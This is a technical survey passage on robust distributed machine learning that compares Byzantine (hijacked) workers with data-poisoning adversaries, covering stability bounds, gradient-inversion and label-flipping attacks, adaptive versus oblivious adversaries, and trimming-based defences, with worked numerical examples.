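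### Why the training loss can hide the difference

In the Byzantine example, the average honest training loss is zero at every θ because the five 1s and the five −1s cancel, so the Byzantine workers can move θ any distance without raising that loss. Suppose the honest worker whose example changed draws its data from a source that produces 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected loss on unseen data then has slope −0.05. In the run where the worker drew 1, θ moves by −1.5γ per round, so after T rounds the expected loss on unseen data is 0.075γT while the training loss is still zero.

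A proof about optimization error considers a single run and compares the server's output with the average of the honest gradients at the same θ. The robustness condition gives the same bound on that error whether the adversary sends false gradients or computes true gradients on false data. The proof doesn't use the regularity of poisoned gradients, which matters only when comparing two runs.

The server's error also affects the two bounds differently. The optimization bound from the previous section depends on the squared error, so the damage is of order κ, or f/n for a good rule. The stability bound depends on the distance between two runs, which grows with the error itself, so it contains √κ. With 1% of the workers corrupted, f/n is 0.01 but its square root is 0.1.

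### From instability to generalization error

Stability gives only an upper limit on the generalization error, so a less stable method need not generalize worse. Boudou and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the generalization error can be computed exactly. Each worker holds one example. One honest worker's example takes one of two values with equal probability, while every other honest worker always holds the same value, so there are only two possible honest training sets, which differ in one example. With the linear loss, the size of the generalization error equals the largest difference in loss between the two trained models, divided by 4(n − f).

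For n/3 ≤ f < n/2, they used this construction to prove that some Byzantine attack causes a larger generalization error than any poisoning attack, by a factor of order

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)).

With 15 workers, this expression is 2 when five are corrupted and about 3 when seven are. In a large system it is 2.6 when 45% of the workers are corrupted and 5.2 at 49%, so it becomes large only when the corrupted share is very close to one half. The constants omitted from the expression also matter. With five corrupted workers out of 15, the attack in the proof changes the average by 1.6, while poisoning can change it by at most 1.2. With seven, the numbers are about 2.4 and 2.0.

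The absolute difference is small because only one honest worker's data are random. In the example with five corrupted workers, the Byzantine attack causes a generalization error of 0.04γT, and poisoning can cause at most 0.03γT. With 1,500 workers and 500 corrupted, the ratio between the two errors would be similar, but both would be about a hundred times smaller. The theorem proves that the adversaries differ in power, but not that the difference is large in a system with many workers.

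A simulation with 15 workers, one example each and five rounds of training gave results consistent with the theory. The researchers varied f from 1 to 7 and set γ = C = 1. Their Byzantine workers watched for the changed example and then sent the most extreme values SMEA would still accept. Under poisoning, the measured instability closely followed the upper bound, which rises from 1.4 at f = 1 to 10 at f = 7. The Byzantine attack caused much more instability, which grew with f. This instability was closer to the Byzantine bound when the researchers calculated the bound with a κ estimated from the simulation instead of the worst-case κ. The data came from the construction for the poisoning proof, so the simulation does not measure how often such instability occurs in real training.

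### What earlier experiments found

Experiments suggested a difference before any theory explained it. In 2023, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them corrupted, and very different data on each worker. They compared label flipping, in which the corrupted workers train on false labels, with three attacks in which Byzantine workers send manipulated gradients. Some runs used neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients before the server aggregates them. The table gives accuracy on unseen images, averaged over five runs. Without corrupted workers, accuracy was 98.0%.

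| Aggregation rule | Label flipping | Three Byzantine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean with neighbour mixing | 94.8% | 79.0% to 84.8% |
| Geometric median with neighbour mixing | 94.2% | 75.3% to 86.3% |
| Geometric median | 93.9% | 57.9% to 92.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9% | 27.5% to 76.2% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With either version of it, and with the trimmed mean after mixing, every Byzantine attack did more harm than label flipping. But with the plain trimmed mean, label flipping reduced accuracy to 36.9%, while two of the Byzantine attacks left it at 70.0% and 76.2%. The plain trimmed mean's accuracy under label flipping also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

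Boudou and colleagues cite these results and four other papers as evidence of the gap that their theory explains, but the connection is weaker than that suggests. Four workers out of 17 is less than a third, so the experiment falls outside the range in which they proved a gap, and neural networks do not have convex losses. Accuracy on unseen images also reflects both optimization error and generalization error, and the table does not separate them. Label flipping is one simple attack, and stronger poisoning might have done as much harm as the manipulated gradients.

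### How far the proved gap reaches

When fewer than one third of workers are corrupted, it is not known whether Byzantine workers can do more than a constant factor more harm than poisoned data. The best lower bound on the instability they add is of order f/(n − 2f), which is less than twice the poisoning term f/(n − f), but the upper bound is of order √κ. With one corrupted worker in 100, and ignoring constants, the Byzantine lower bound and the poisoning term are both about 0.01, while the Byzantine upper bound is 0.2. Byzantine workers could therefore do about as much harm as poisoned data, or up to about twenty times as much.

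Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is correct for gradient descent with SMEA. They reason that when f is below n/3, the f Byzantine workers and half of the honest workers are too few to fill a group of n − f. With three Byzantine workers out of 15, the server needs 12 gradients, but the Byzantine workers and half of the honest workers supply only nine. Any group that includes all the Byzantine gradients must then include honest gradients from both halves. This increases the group's variance, so the Byzantine workers have to send more moderate values to be selected.

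Robust training may be impossible when more than one third of the workers are Byzantine. If disagreement among honest gradients grows with their average at a rate B, the tolerable fraction of Byzantine workers falls to 1/(2 + B²). For smooth convex losses on the workers, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues derive a general value for B² that is never below 1, which puts the limit at one third or lower. That leaves almost none of the range in which Boudou and colleagues proved a gap. Particular problems can have a smaller B, as the linear construction does because its gradients do not depend on θ.

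The Byzantine bound is smaller when the honest workers hold similar data. If every worker uses its full data set in each round, ζ can replace one factor of C in the added term, which becomes 2γCζT√κ. The lower bound relies on the opposite case, in which half of the honest gradients equal C and the other half equal −C.

The proof that Byzantine workers do more harm also covers only SMEA and convex losses that may be flat or linear. For strongly convex losses, the added instability with SMEA is at most of order C²/μ times f/(n − 2f) under poisoning, and C²/μ times √κ under Byzantine workers. With seven corrupted workers out of 15, f/(n − 2f) is 7 and √κ is 15. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the adversaries differ in the harm they do.

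The same limitation applies to non-convex losses. In the 2025 version of their work, Boudou and colleagues studied the trimmed mean with randomly chosen examples and a learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the round. As workers hold more data, the poisoning bound under one such schedule falls as 1/m, while the Byzantine bound falls only as 1/√m. The trimmed mean allows the better bound because its output, unlike SMEA's, cannot jump when the gradients change slightly.

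### Fresh data and curved losses

The gap is compatible with the finding of Farhadkhani and colleagues that the two adversaries do damage of the same order. In their main setting, honest workers draw a new example in every round, so training minimizes the loss on the whole population directly and there is no separate generalization error to add. Boudou and colleagues study workers that collect a fixed data set before training and reuse it, which is closer to common practice.

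The shape of the loss also differs. In the Byzantine example, the expected loss on unseen data is a straight line with no minimum, so it does not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition that Farhadkhani and colleagues assume.

A short calculation shows that curvature limits the total harm even when workers reuse fixed data. Suppose that the honest training loss and the population loss are both L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with minima at a and b. If the optimization error is at most ρ, strong convexity places the trained parameters θ̂ within a squared distance of 2ρ/μ from a. Smoothness then gives

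R(θ̂) − min R ≤ (L/2) · ‖θ̂ − b‖² ≤ 2Kρ + L · ‖a − b‖²,

where K = L/μ is the condition number. The distance between a and b depends only on the honest data, so no adversary can affect it. The best guaranteed ρ is of the same order for both adversaries when K is moderate and f stays well below n/2. Under those conditions, the guarantee for total loss on unseen data is also of the same order for both, apart from the error that comes from having limited honest data. The linear loss escapes this limit because the parameter can drift any distance without raising the training loss.

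## Can poisoned data reproduce what a hijacked machine would send?

Poisoned data can sometimes reproduce what a hijacked machine would send, depending on the model and on whether the poisoner can change its data during training. A poisoner can send only gradients that some data point produces, and it normally has to choose its data before training begins. A hijacked machine has neither limit, and the Byzantine attack that Boudou and colleagues constructed used both freedoms.

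### Which gradients data can produce

At any given θ, the possible messages form nested sets. The largest contains every vector with one entry per model parameter, and a Byzantine worker can send any of them. The next contains the gradients that the loss function gives on arbitrary numerical inputs. The gradients of valid data, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, form a smaller set. A poisoner who can change only the labels of existing examples can produce the fewest messages.

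These sets can differ greatly in size. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A small network for classifying these images can have 1.6 million parameters. For a fixed label, the gradients of single images therefore form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions in a space of 1.6 million. A poisoner can combine the gradients of several images, but it needs more than 500 images just to have as many adjustable numbers as the network has parameters.

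In linear regression, by contrast, poisoned data can produce any gradient. If the model predicts w·x for an input x with label y, the squared-error loss ½(w·x − y)² has gradient (w·x − y)x. To produce a vector g, the poisoner sets x = g and y = w·g − 1, so that w·x − y equals 1 and the gradient equals g. This works only if nobody limits the size of inputs and labels.

Logistic regression, the standard linear method for sorting data into two classes, lies in between. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that, at parameters w, the gradient g of any data point satisfies approximately w·g ≥ −0.28. The same limit applies to averages of many points. Data can therefore pull the parameters towards zero with any force but push them away from zero only weakly. If a poisoner wants training to end at a particular w, the poisoned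 points must cancel the honest gradient there. When the honest points have an average gradient h with w·h = 0.14, each poisoned point can offset at most 0.28, so the poisoner needs at least one point for every two honest ones. Under plain averaging, a Byzantine worker could cancel the honest gradient with a single message.

### A fixed data set that matches a gradient attack

Even when data can produce every gradient, a poisoner still has to choose its data in advance. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one kind of system this makes no difference to where training can end up. In personalized federated learning, each user i fits a personal model φᵢ to its own data, and the server maintains a shared model θ that stays close to all of them. Together they minimize

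Σ [Lᵢ(φᵢ) + λ‖θ − φᵢ‖²],

where Lᵢ is the loss on user i's data and λ sets the strength of the pull between the models. In each round, user i sends the gradient of its penalty term, 2λ(θ − φᵢ). The server adds up these messages and takes a step against the sum.

An attacker controls one user and wants the shared model to reach some target. The theorem states that an attack whose messages settle down over time can bring the shared model to the target if and only if fixed data sets can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes. The harder direction, from messages to data, takes two steps:

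1. From gradients to a personal model: suppose the attacker's messages settle at g while the shared model settles at θ*. A user with the fixed personal model φ = θ* − g/(2λ) would also send g at θ*. The messages of all users therefore balance there, and because the losses are convex, such a point is a minimum.
2. From a personal model to data: the attacker labels many inputs with the answers that φ would give. With enough such data, the system fits a personal model very close to φ, and the shared model ends up very close to the target.

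For example, let λ = 1 and suppose that three honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0. The attacker wants the shared model to reach 1. At θ = 1 the honest messages add up to 6, so the attacker must send −6. A personal model of 4 produces this message, since 2(1 − 4) = −6. If the attacker submits enough data labelled by a model with parameter 4, the shared model settles at the average of 0, 0, 0 and 4, which is 1.

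The theorem requires convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also requires that any user who supplies enough honest data can recover its preferred model, whatever the others submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last requirement. Deep networks generally do not, because swapping neurons changes the parameters without changing the function, so there is no single correct set of parameters to recover. The result can still apply to the last layer of a network if the developer freezes the other layers.

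The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker may need. In linear regression one data point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users N and its label in proportion to N², so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker could instead submit on the order of N² points with inputs of ordinary size. In a test on handwritten digits, 2,000 poisoned points were effective against 60,000 honest ones.

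The server in this system does not use a robust aggregation rule, and the equivalence theorem does not cover the trimmed mean or SMEA. Replacing the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance adds some protection because it caps the length of every message. The equivalence still holds under this penalty, but both attacks may reach fewer targets. In an experiment with ten honest users, one user who sent manipulated gradients took over the shared model under the squared penalty but failed under the plain one.

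In the theorem, the attacker can also tailor its data to the honest users' data. This helps explain why the theorem does not conflict with the stability gap between the two adversaries. In the stability comparison, one honest example changes while the poison stays the same.

Because of the equivalence, some impossibility results for hijacked machines also apply to poisoned data. If F of N users submit poisoned data, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest users' preferred models will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. With two poisoners among ten users, this limit is a quarter of that largest distance.

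### Neural networks when the poisoner can rewrite its data

There is no such theorem for neural networks, and the evidence comes from experiments. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tested how well images can imitate malicious gradients. Its method adapts gradient inversion, which other researchers had used to reconstruct private training data from its gradients. The attacker computes the gradient it wants to send, then searches for valid images whose gradients come close to it. The attacker knows the current parameters but not the honest data in the current batch, so it uses a separate sample from the same source.

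In the main experiment, a convolutional network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by ordinary gradient descent with plain averaging. When poisoned images made up 1% of each batch, three of four runs diverged. The researchers also tested Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. Multi-Krum made training more robust overall, but 5% poison still sharply reduced accuracy when the rule was set to tolerate 10% corruption.

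The attack largely failed against Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each update based on the size of recent gradients. The table compares poisoned images with direct gradient manipulation, with the same underlying attack and plain averaging in both cases. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Corrupted share of each batch | Best accuracy, manipulated gradients | Best accuracy, poisoned images | Passes through the data before the best accuracy, poisoned images |
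|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

Direct gradient attacks were more effective overall than poisoned images. Manipulated gradients destroyed the model at the lowest level shown, while poisoned images slowed training by a factor of more than five at the highest. Poisoned images also harmed a different type of network, a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but the attacks were less successful and needed more poison. Two of the three attacks reduced the transformer to guessing once the poisoned share was high enough. The attack weakened when Bouaziz and colleagues required the poisoned images to stay close to real ones.

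In these experiments, the attacker could make new images at every training step, in response to the latest parameters. This removes the limit on timing, so the experiments test only the limit on which gradients can be produced from data. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now and leave open what an attacker could achieve with fewer chances to intervene.

Poison that stays fixed throughout training has done much less damage to neural networks. Lu and colleagues report that an earlier attack with 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy by 1.11 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 5.54 on CIFAR-10. Changing the parameters directly by a roughly similar amount did far more harm. On handwritten digits, the poisoned data moved a convolutional network's parameters by 74% of their original size, but a direct change of 50% lowered accuracy by almost 25 points. The network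 was therefore vulnerable to parameter changes of this size, but the attack had not found data that would make training produce the harmful ones. Lu and colleagues went on to find more damaging data, and later attacks may too.

In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) restricted the attacker further by fixing the images and letting it change only labels. With ten classes, each image can produce only ten gradients, one for each label. Their attacker picked the label changes that turned the server's average furthest against the honest gradient. These changes generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. For a fixed number of changes, choosing from a larger pool of examples often did more harm than changing a larger share of the labels in a smaller pool.

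The attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, where it was nearly as effective as a standard gradient attack. This comparison overstates how closely poisoned labels can match a Byzantine worker, because the gradient attack used a fixed strength and was not the worst possible one. The trimmed mean also removed only 10% of the values at each end, while the corrupted share reached 45%, and the attacker could see the model and choose new labels in every round.

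### Choosing the poison before or after seeing the data

A poisoner who must choose the poisoned data before training might still see the honest data first. Statisticians distinguish an oblivious adversary, which must choose its corruption before anyone draws the sample, from an adaptive one, which sees the sample and then corrupts part of it. Both act before the algorithm runs, so neither can respond to the parameters during training.

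*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much this knowledge can matter. An algorithm counts the heads in 10,000 fair coin flips and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary can bias the coin slightly, but this barely changes the chance of acceptance. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and then force acceptance by altering at most 50 flips, or 0.5% of the data.

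The defence is to collect more data than the algorithm needs and run it on a random subsample. The adversary cannot tailor its changes to the subsample because it does not know which points the algorithm will use. Blanc and colleagues proved that this works when the adversary may only add data, and conjectured that it works in general. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the general case. If an algorithm uses n points, a sample of order

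n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴

is enough, where k is the number of values into which the adversary may turn a point, and δ is the largest acceptable change in the probability of any outcome.

The amount of extra data needed can be large. Suppose an algorithm must estimate how many of a million possible values occur, knowing that those that occur are equally likely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1,000 samples are enough against an adversary that deletes data obliviously, but about a million are needed against an adaptive one. With few samples, the estimate depends on how often values repeat, and an adversary that sees the sample can delete the repeats.

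In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in the standard problem of deciding whether the mean of a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution is zero or at least a given distance from zero. When the dimension is very large, an adaptive adversary that corrupts a fraction ε of the data multiplies the required sample size by about 1/ε compared with an oblivious one, which is a factor of about 100 at 1% corruption. Estimating the mean involves no such gap, and the gap in testing also appears to vanish for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

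In extreme cases, no amount of data makes up the difference. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that an algorithm can learn when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does. Their example, which they call somewhat contrived, has infinitely many possible values, so k in the formula above is unlimited.

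Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence where oblivious adversaries are weaker, but Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness, since a defender can get most of the same protection by collecting more data. Collecting more data points is easier than adding whole workers. If an operator treated each worker's data set as one sample, a method for ten workers would need around 10,000 under the formula, even before the other factors.

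### Why large models can be easier to poison

In very large linear models, poisoned data can sometimes fix the outcome without any knowledge of the honest data. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied training in which the server applies a robust rule to the gradients of individual data points. The rule is either the geometric median or the clipped mean, which shortens every long gradient before averaging. There are H honest points, P poisoned points and D parameters, and the honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Hoang proved that if

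D ≥ 169H²/P²,

then for any target model there is, with probability at least 1 − 2/D, a poisoned data set that makes the robust gradient zero at the target. Training that reaches the target then stays there.

Honest gradients in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. In the geometric median, each gradient pulls the result towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is. The honest pulls mostly cancel, and their average has a length of at most about 12/√D, where D is the number of parameters. With 1.69 million parameters this is 0.0092, so 100 honest points together pull with a force of less than 1, and one poisoned point with zero gradient is enough to hold the median at zero.

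Data with zero gradient at the target model are easy to make in linear regression. The poisoner draws ordinary inputs and labels each one with the target model's answer. It can do this before training and without seeing any honest data, and the inputs look exactly like honest ones. The attack doesn't require the ability to send arbitrary messages or react during training.

The proof also requires H, the number of honest points, to be at least 6,272 · D ln D, which is about 150 billion for 1.69 million parameters. A variant covers smaller data sets but needs at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned points. The theorem does not show that training reaches the target from another starting point. Hoang also states the result for logistic regression, but the proof for the clipped mean assumes that logistic data can produce any gradient, and the limit found by Lu and colleagues rules that out. The geometric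 median avoids this problem because a point whose inputs are all zero has zero gradient.

Hoang's experiments suggest that other rules are vulnerable too. In a linear regression with 5,000 honest points, two corrupted inputs did serious damage under the trimmed mean when the model was large. However, the simulated attacker sent gradients directly and could change them during training, so the experiments do not test data fixed before training.

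Combining data by source should make large models harder to poison, because the average gradient of many honest points is more informative than the gradient of one. Hoang conjectures that if each honest source supplies m points, a model must be about m times larger before poisoners gain full control, where H and P are now numbers of sources. For neural networks, Hoang offers only informal arguments and expects full control to require larger models than the formula suggests.

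## What can be promised when the adversary holds some machines and some of everyone's data?

Training can still keep the optimization error within a provable limit if the adversary controls fewer than half of the workers and less than half of the data at each remaining worker. This requires a second layer of defence, because a limit on the number of corrupted workers does not protect against a contaminated source that supplies data to every worker.

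In the earlier case, 1% of the examples came from a bad supplier and the operator shuffled all the data across 100 workers. A worker that receives 1,000 examples then has only about a one in 23,000 chance of receiving no bad ones, but no worker is likely to have a much larger share of bad examples than the whole data set. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) includes a proof that randomly dividing a contaminated data set into large enough parts very probably leaves every part with a share of bad points at most slightly above the overall share.

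### The combined model

Farhadkhani and colleagues study an adversary that can corrupt all the data of up to f workers and b of the m points at each of the remaining n − f workers. The goal of training is a low average loss over the m − b untouched points at each of those remaining workers. The gradient noise σ² now measures how far the gradients on a worker's untouched points vary, and ζ² measures how far the workers' averages over those points differ. Setting b = 0 gives the model of the earlier sections, and setting n = 1 and f = 0 gives ordinary poisoning of a single data set.

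Having both f and b is useful even when all the poison comes from one source. If each of the 100 workers receives only 20 examples, most receive no bad example and some receive one, but about two workers receive more than one. An operator can set b = 1 and count those two workers towards f.

For this adversary, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an optimization error below the order of

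(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ.

The ζ² part is the floor already known for wholly poisoned workers. The proof of the σ² part applies the same two-run argument to data points instead of workers. All the workers in that proof hold the same data, so more workers would add no information and would not lower the σ² part.

### Trimming twice

The matching defence trims once at each worker and once at the server. In each round:

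1. The server broadcasts θₜ.
2. Each honest worker computes a separate gradient for every one of its m points. In each coordinate it drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest.
3. The workers send their results, and the server combines them with the trimmed mean, dropping f values at each end.
4. The server takes a step of length 1/L against the combined vector.

Trimming only at the server would fail. If the gradient is 1 on every good point and −100 on the poisoned tenth of each worker's data, every worker's plain average is −9.1, so the server has no outlier to drop and moves the model in the wrong direction. If each worker trims its own gradients before averaging, it sends 1.

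Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the starting error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μT/L) over T rounds, and that the error which remains is at most

(λ′σ² + 3λλ′σ² + 3λζ²)/μ.

Here λ is the robustness coefficient of the server's trimmed mean, and λ′ is given by the same formula with b and m in place of f and n. The bound also holds if the f workers are Byzantine. The adversary therefore gains at most a constant factor in optimization error by hijacking those machines rather than poisoning their data, even when everyone else's data is also partly poisoned.

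The term 3λλ′σ² appears only when both kinds of corruption are present. Local trimming leaves each honest worker with an error whose square is at most λ′σ². These errors can differ between workers, which spreads out the honest messages and makes the f corrupted workers harder to detect. The term does not change the order of the bound while f is well below n/2, but it exceeds λ′σ² once about 5% of workers are corrupted. With 10% of the workers wholly corrupted, 10% of the points corrupted at each of the others, and ζ² = σ² = μ = 1, the three terms are 0.84, 2.14 and 2.53. The lower bound contains no such product, so part of this term may come from the proof technique.

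Local trimming also takes a lot of memory and computation. Training software normally adds up the gradients over a batch as it computes them, but trimming requires storing each point's gradient separately. For 1,000 points and a network of 1.6 million parameters, each worker must store 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and find the extremes among 1,000 values for every parameter.

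The theorem also assumes that each worker uses its whole file in every round. Small random batches would take less computation, but the share of poisoned points varies from batch to batch. If 10% of a file is poisoned, about one in 600 random batches of ten points contains five or more poisoned points, and trimming cannot protect such a batch. However, the number of rounds is modest. With a condition number of 10, about 70 rounds reduce the starting error a thousandfold.

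### Is it worse to lose whole workers or a slice of everyone's data?

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that corrupting whole workers is more harmful than spreading poison thinly when the adversary corrupts the same share of all data and the workers' data differ significantly. They base this on the fact that the error from thinly spread poison does not depend on ζ². But the error from wholly corrupted workers does not depend on σ², so which kind of corruption is more harmful depends on whether ζ² or σ² is larger.

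If 100 workers hold 1,000 points each, an adversary that corrupts 10% of the points can corrupt all the data of ten workers, or 100 points at every worker. The table gives the range that must contain the best guaranteed error when μ = 1. The lower figure comes from the two-run argument, with the loss scaled so that its Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant is 1. The upper figure is what trimming guarantees against that kind of corruption alone.

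| Variation in the honest data | Ten workers wholly corrupted | 10% of every worker's data corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ζ² = 4, σ² = 1 | 0.056 to 1.69 | 0.014 to 0.42 |
| ζ² = 1, σ² = 4 | 0.014 to 0.42 | 0.056 to 1.69 |

Swapping the values of ζ² and σ² swaps the results. In these bounds, whole-worker corruption is worse only where ζ² exceeds σ². But the ranges in each row overlap, so the theory proves a difference only when one quantity is about 30 times the other. The factors of 3 in the combined formula arise because the proof handles both kinds of corruption at once. They disappear when only one kind is present, so the crossing point is at σ² = ζ², not at σ² = 3ζ² as the combined formula seems to imply.

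The conclusion of Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore holds only if the workers' averages differ more than single examples do within one worker. When all workers draw from the same source, the opposite holds. In that case ζ² is only about σ²/m, so with 1,000 points per worker, the bound for spread poison is about 1,000 times the bound for wholly corrupted workers.

An operator who owns the data can partly choose which problem to face, and should keep each supplier's data on its own worker if worried about suppliers, or shuffle it across workers if worried about machines. If workers hold equal amounts of data, the variance of the pooled honest gradients is the variance within workers (at most σ²) plus the variance between them (at most ζ²). Shuffling moves nearly all of this variance inside the workers. If a tenth of the suppliers are bad, the error is of order 0.1 · ζ²/μ when each supplier's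 data stays on its own worker, and of order 0.1 · (σ² + ζ²)/μ after shuffling, which is always larger. Shuffling helps against hijacked machines because a corrupted worker can't deviate much without standing out when the honest workers have nearly identical data.

### Why larger files help against only one of them

Statisticians study the underlying problem as learning from untrusted batches. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced it with the example of using data from people's phones to learn which words they mean when they mistype. Each phone supplies little data, and saboteurs may operate a few of the phones. Here, each of n sources supplies m samples, and an adversary chooses all the samples from f of the sources.

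If each worker flips the same fair coin 100 times and reports the share of heads, for example, honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a corrupted tenth of the workers report 1.0, they stand out and the server drops them. If they report 0.6, two standard deviations too high, they may pass, but they move the overall average only from 0.50 to 0.51. An adversary that instead turns ten tails into heads at every worker moves all the reports to about 0.6, and none stands out. With 10,000 flips per worker, corrupted workers that stay within two standard deviations can shift the average by only 0.001, while changing a tenth of every worker's flips from tails to heads still shifts it by 0.1.

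Qiao and Valiant proved that when the honest sources share one distribution and each source supplies a batch of m samples, the best achievable error is of order (f/n)/√m, even with unlimited sources. Error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. If two distributions differ by a small amount α, the distributions of whole batches drawn from them differ by about α√m. An adversary that controls a fraction f/n of the batches can hide a difference of only about f/n between the batch distributions, so it can hide an α of at most order (f/n)/√m.

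The original algorithm needed time exponential in the number of possible outcomes. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gave a fast algorithm that comes within a small logarithmic factor of the limit. For a set of outcomes, it compares their frequency in each batch with the median frequency across all batches. It then deletes batches at random, favouring those furthest from the median, so that each deleted batch is adversarial with probability at least 95%. In simulations with up to 49% corrupted batches, the algorithm did nearly as well as a method given a list of the bad batches. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the batch approach to binary classification. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) still sets its target error at the limit, up to a logarithmic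 factor.

*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) gives the corresponding rates for estimating a single mean. The table shows the part of the squared error caused by corruption, omitting constants and logarithms, and its value for 10% corruption, 1,000 points per worker and σ² = 1.

| Assumption about honest points | Whole batches corrupted | Individual points corrupted |
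|---|---|---|
| Limited variance only | (f/n) · σ²/m = 0.0001 | (b/m) · σ² = 0.1 |
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) | (f/n)² · σ²/m = 0.00001 | (b/m)² · σ² = 0.01 |

The first row agrees with the bounds of Farhadkhani and colleagues when ζ² equals σ²/m, the value it takes by chance. The second row shows how much depends on rare extreme values among the honest points. Large batches reduce that dependence because extreme values partly average out. Ng and colleagues found that if the fourth moment of the honest data is also bounded, batches of 1,000 are enough to give the Gaussian rate whenever the corrupted share is above about 0.1%.

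### Newer work on the mixed adversary

Most research on untrusted batches assumes that the good batches are clean or follow slightly different distributions. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026) let the adversary inspect all the data, then replace every point on f workers and b of the m points on each other worker. The task is to estimate a d-dimensional mean when the honest data have variance at most 1 in every direction.

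Two simple methods fall short. Pooling all the points and treating them as one contaminated sample gives a squared error of order f/n + b/m, because it ignores which points came from the same worker. Cleaning each worker's data separately requires on the order of d·m/b points per worker, far more than most workers would hold. Aliakbarpour and colleagues instead search both levels together for a large set of workers, and a large set of points at each, such that the retained points have small variance in every direction and the workers' cleaned averages lie close together.

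The resulting squared error is of order b/m, which no method can improve on. The wholly corrupted workers don't change this order, because they contribute only on the order of (f/n)/m, which is always smaller than b/m since b is at least 1. With 1,000 points per worker, 4% of workers wholly corrupted and two bad points at each of the others, pooling gives 0.042 and the combined method 0.002, ignoring constants. The proof covers only low levels of corruption, with f/n + 5b/m below 1/18.

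This result also shows a weakness of trimming each coordinate separately. In the bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues, σ² is the variance summed over all parameters, so it can grow in proportion to the number of parameters, as they note. Their lower bound comes from a model with one parameter. If the noise is spread evenly over d directions, the guarantee for two-level trimming is of order d · b/m, while Aliakbarpour and colleagues achieve b/m. Their method needs about d·m/b points in total, before a logarithmic factor, which is 800 million for 1.6 million parameters and b/m = 0.2%. It also estimates only one mean, whereas training would require a new estimate of the average gradient in every round.

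The share of bad data may vary from worker to worker instead of being either b/m or everything. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies samples that each have a known probability of being corrupt. Its results suggest that the best estimators may ignore every sample whose probability is above a threshold, which depends on the probabilities of all the others. Something similar can happen when workers hold different amounts of data. Ng and colleagues found that a single group of similar workers then determines the achievable accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, and that this group sometimes holds only a tiny fraction of the data.

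## If workers can lie only about their data, is plain averaging enough?

Plain averaging can be enough, and even beat the robust rules, when the adversary can change only labels and the workers hold very different data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* for losses under which a false label has a limited effect. Their poisoned workers hold genuine inputs, but any share of those workers' labels may be false. For example, users of an organisation's email system could attack its spam filter by marking spam as legitimate. If the poisoner can also choose inputs of any size, averaging loses its guarantee.

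### Why a false label can do only so much harm

The main example is softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to K classes. The model has a block of weights for each class and uses these weights to compute the probability pₖ that an input a belongs to class k. If the label is b, the gradient is (p_b − 1)·a in block b and pₖ·a in every other block.

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The three blocks of the gradient are −0.3a, 0.2a and 0.1a. If the poisoner changes the label to the third class, the blocks become 0.7a, 0.2a and −0.9a, and the gradient's length rises from 0.37‖a‖ to 1.16‖a‖. Peng and colleagues proved that this length never exceeds 2‖a‖, whatever the label and the parameters.

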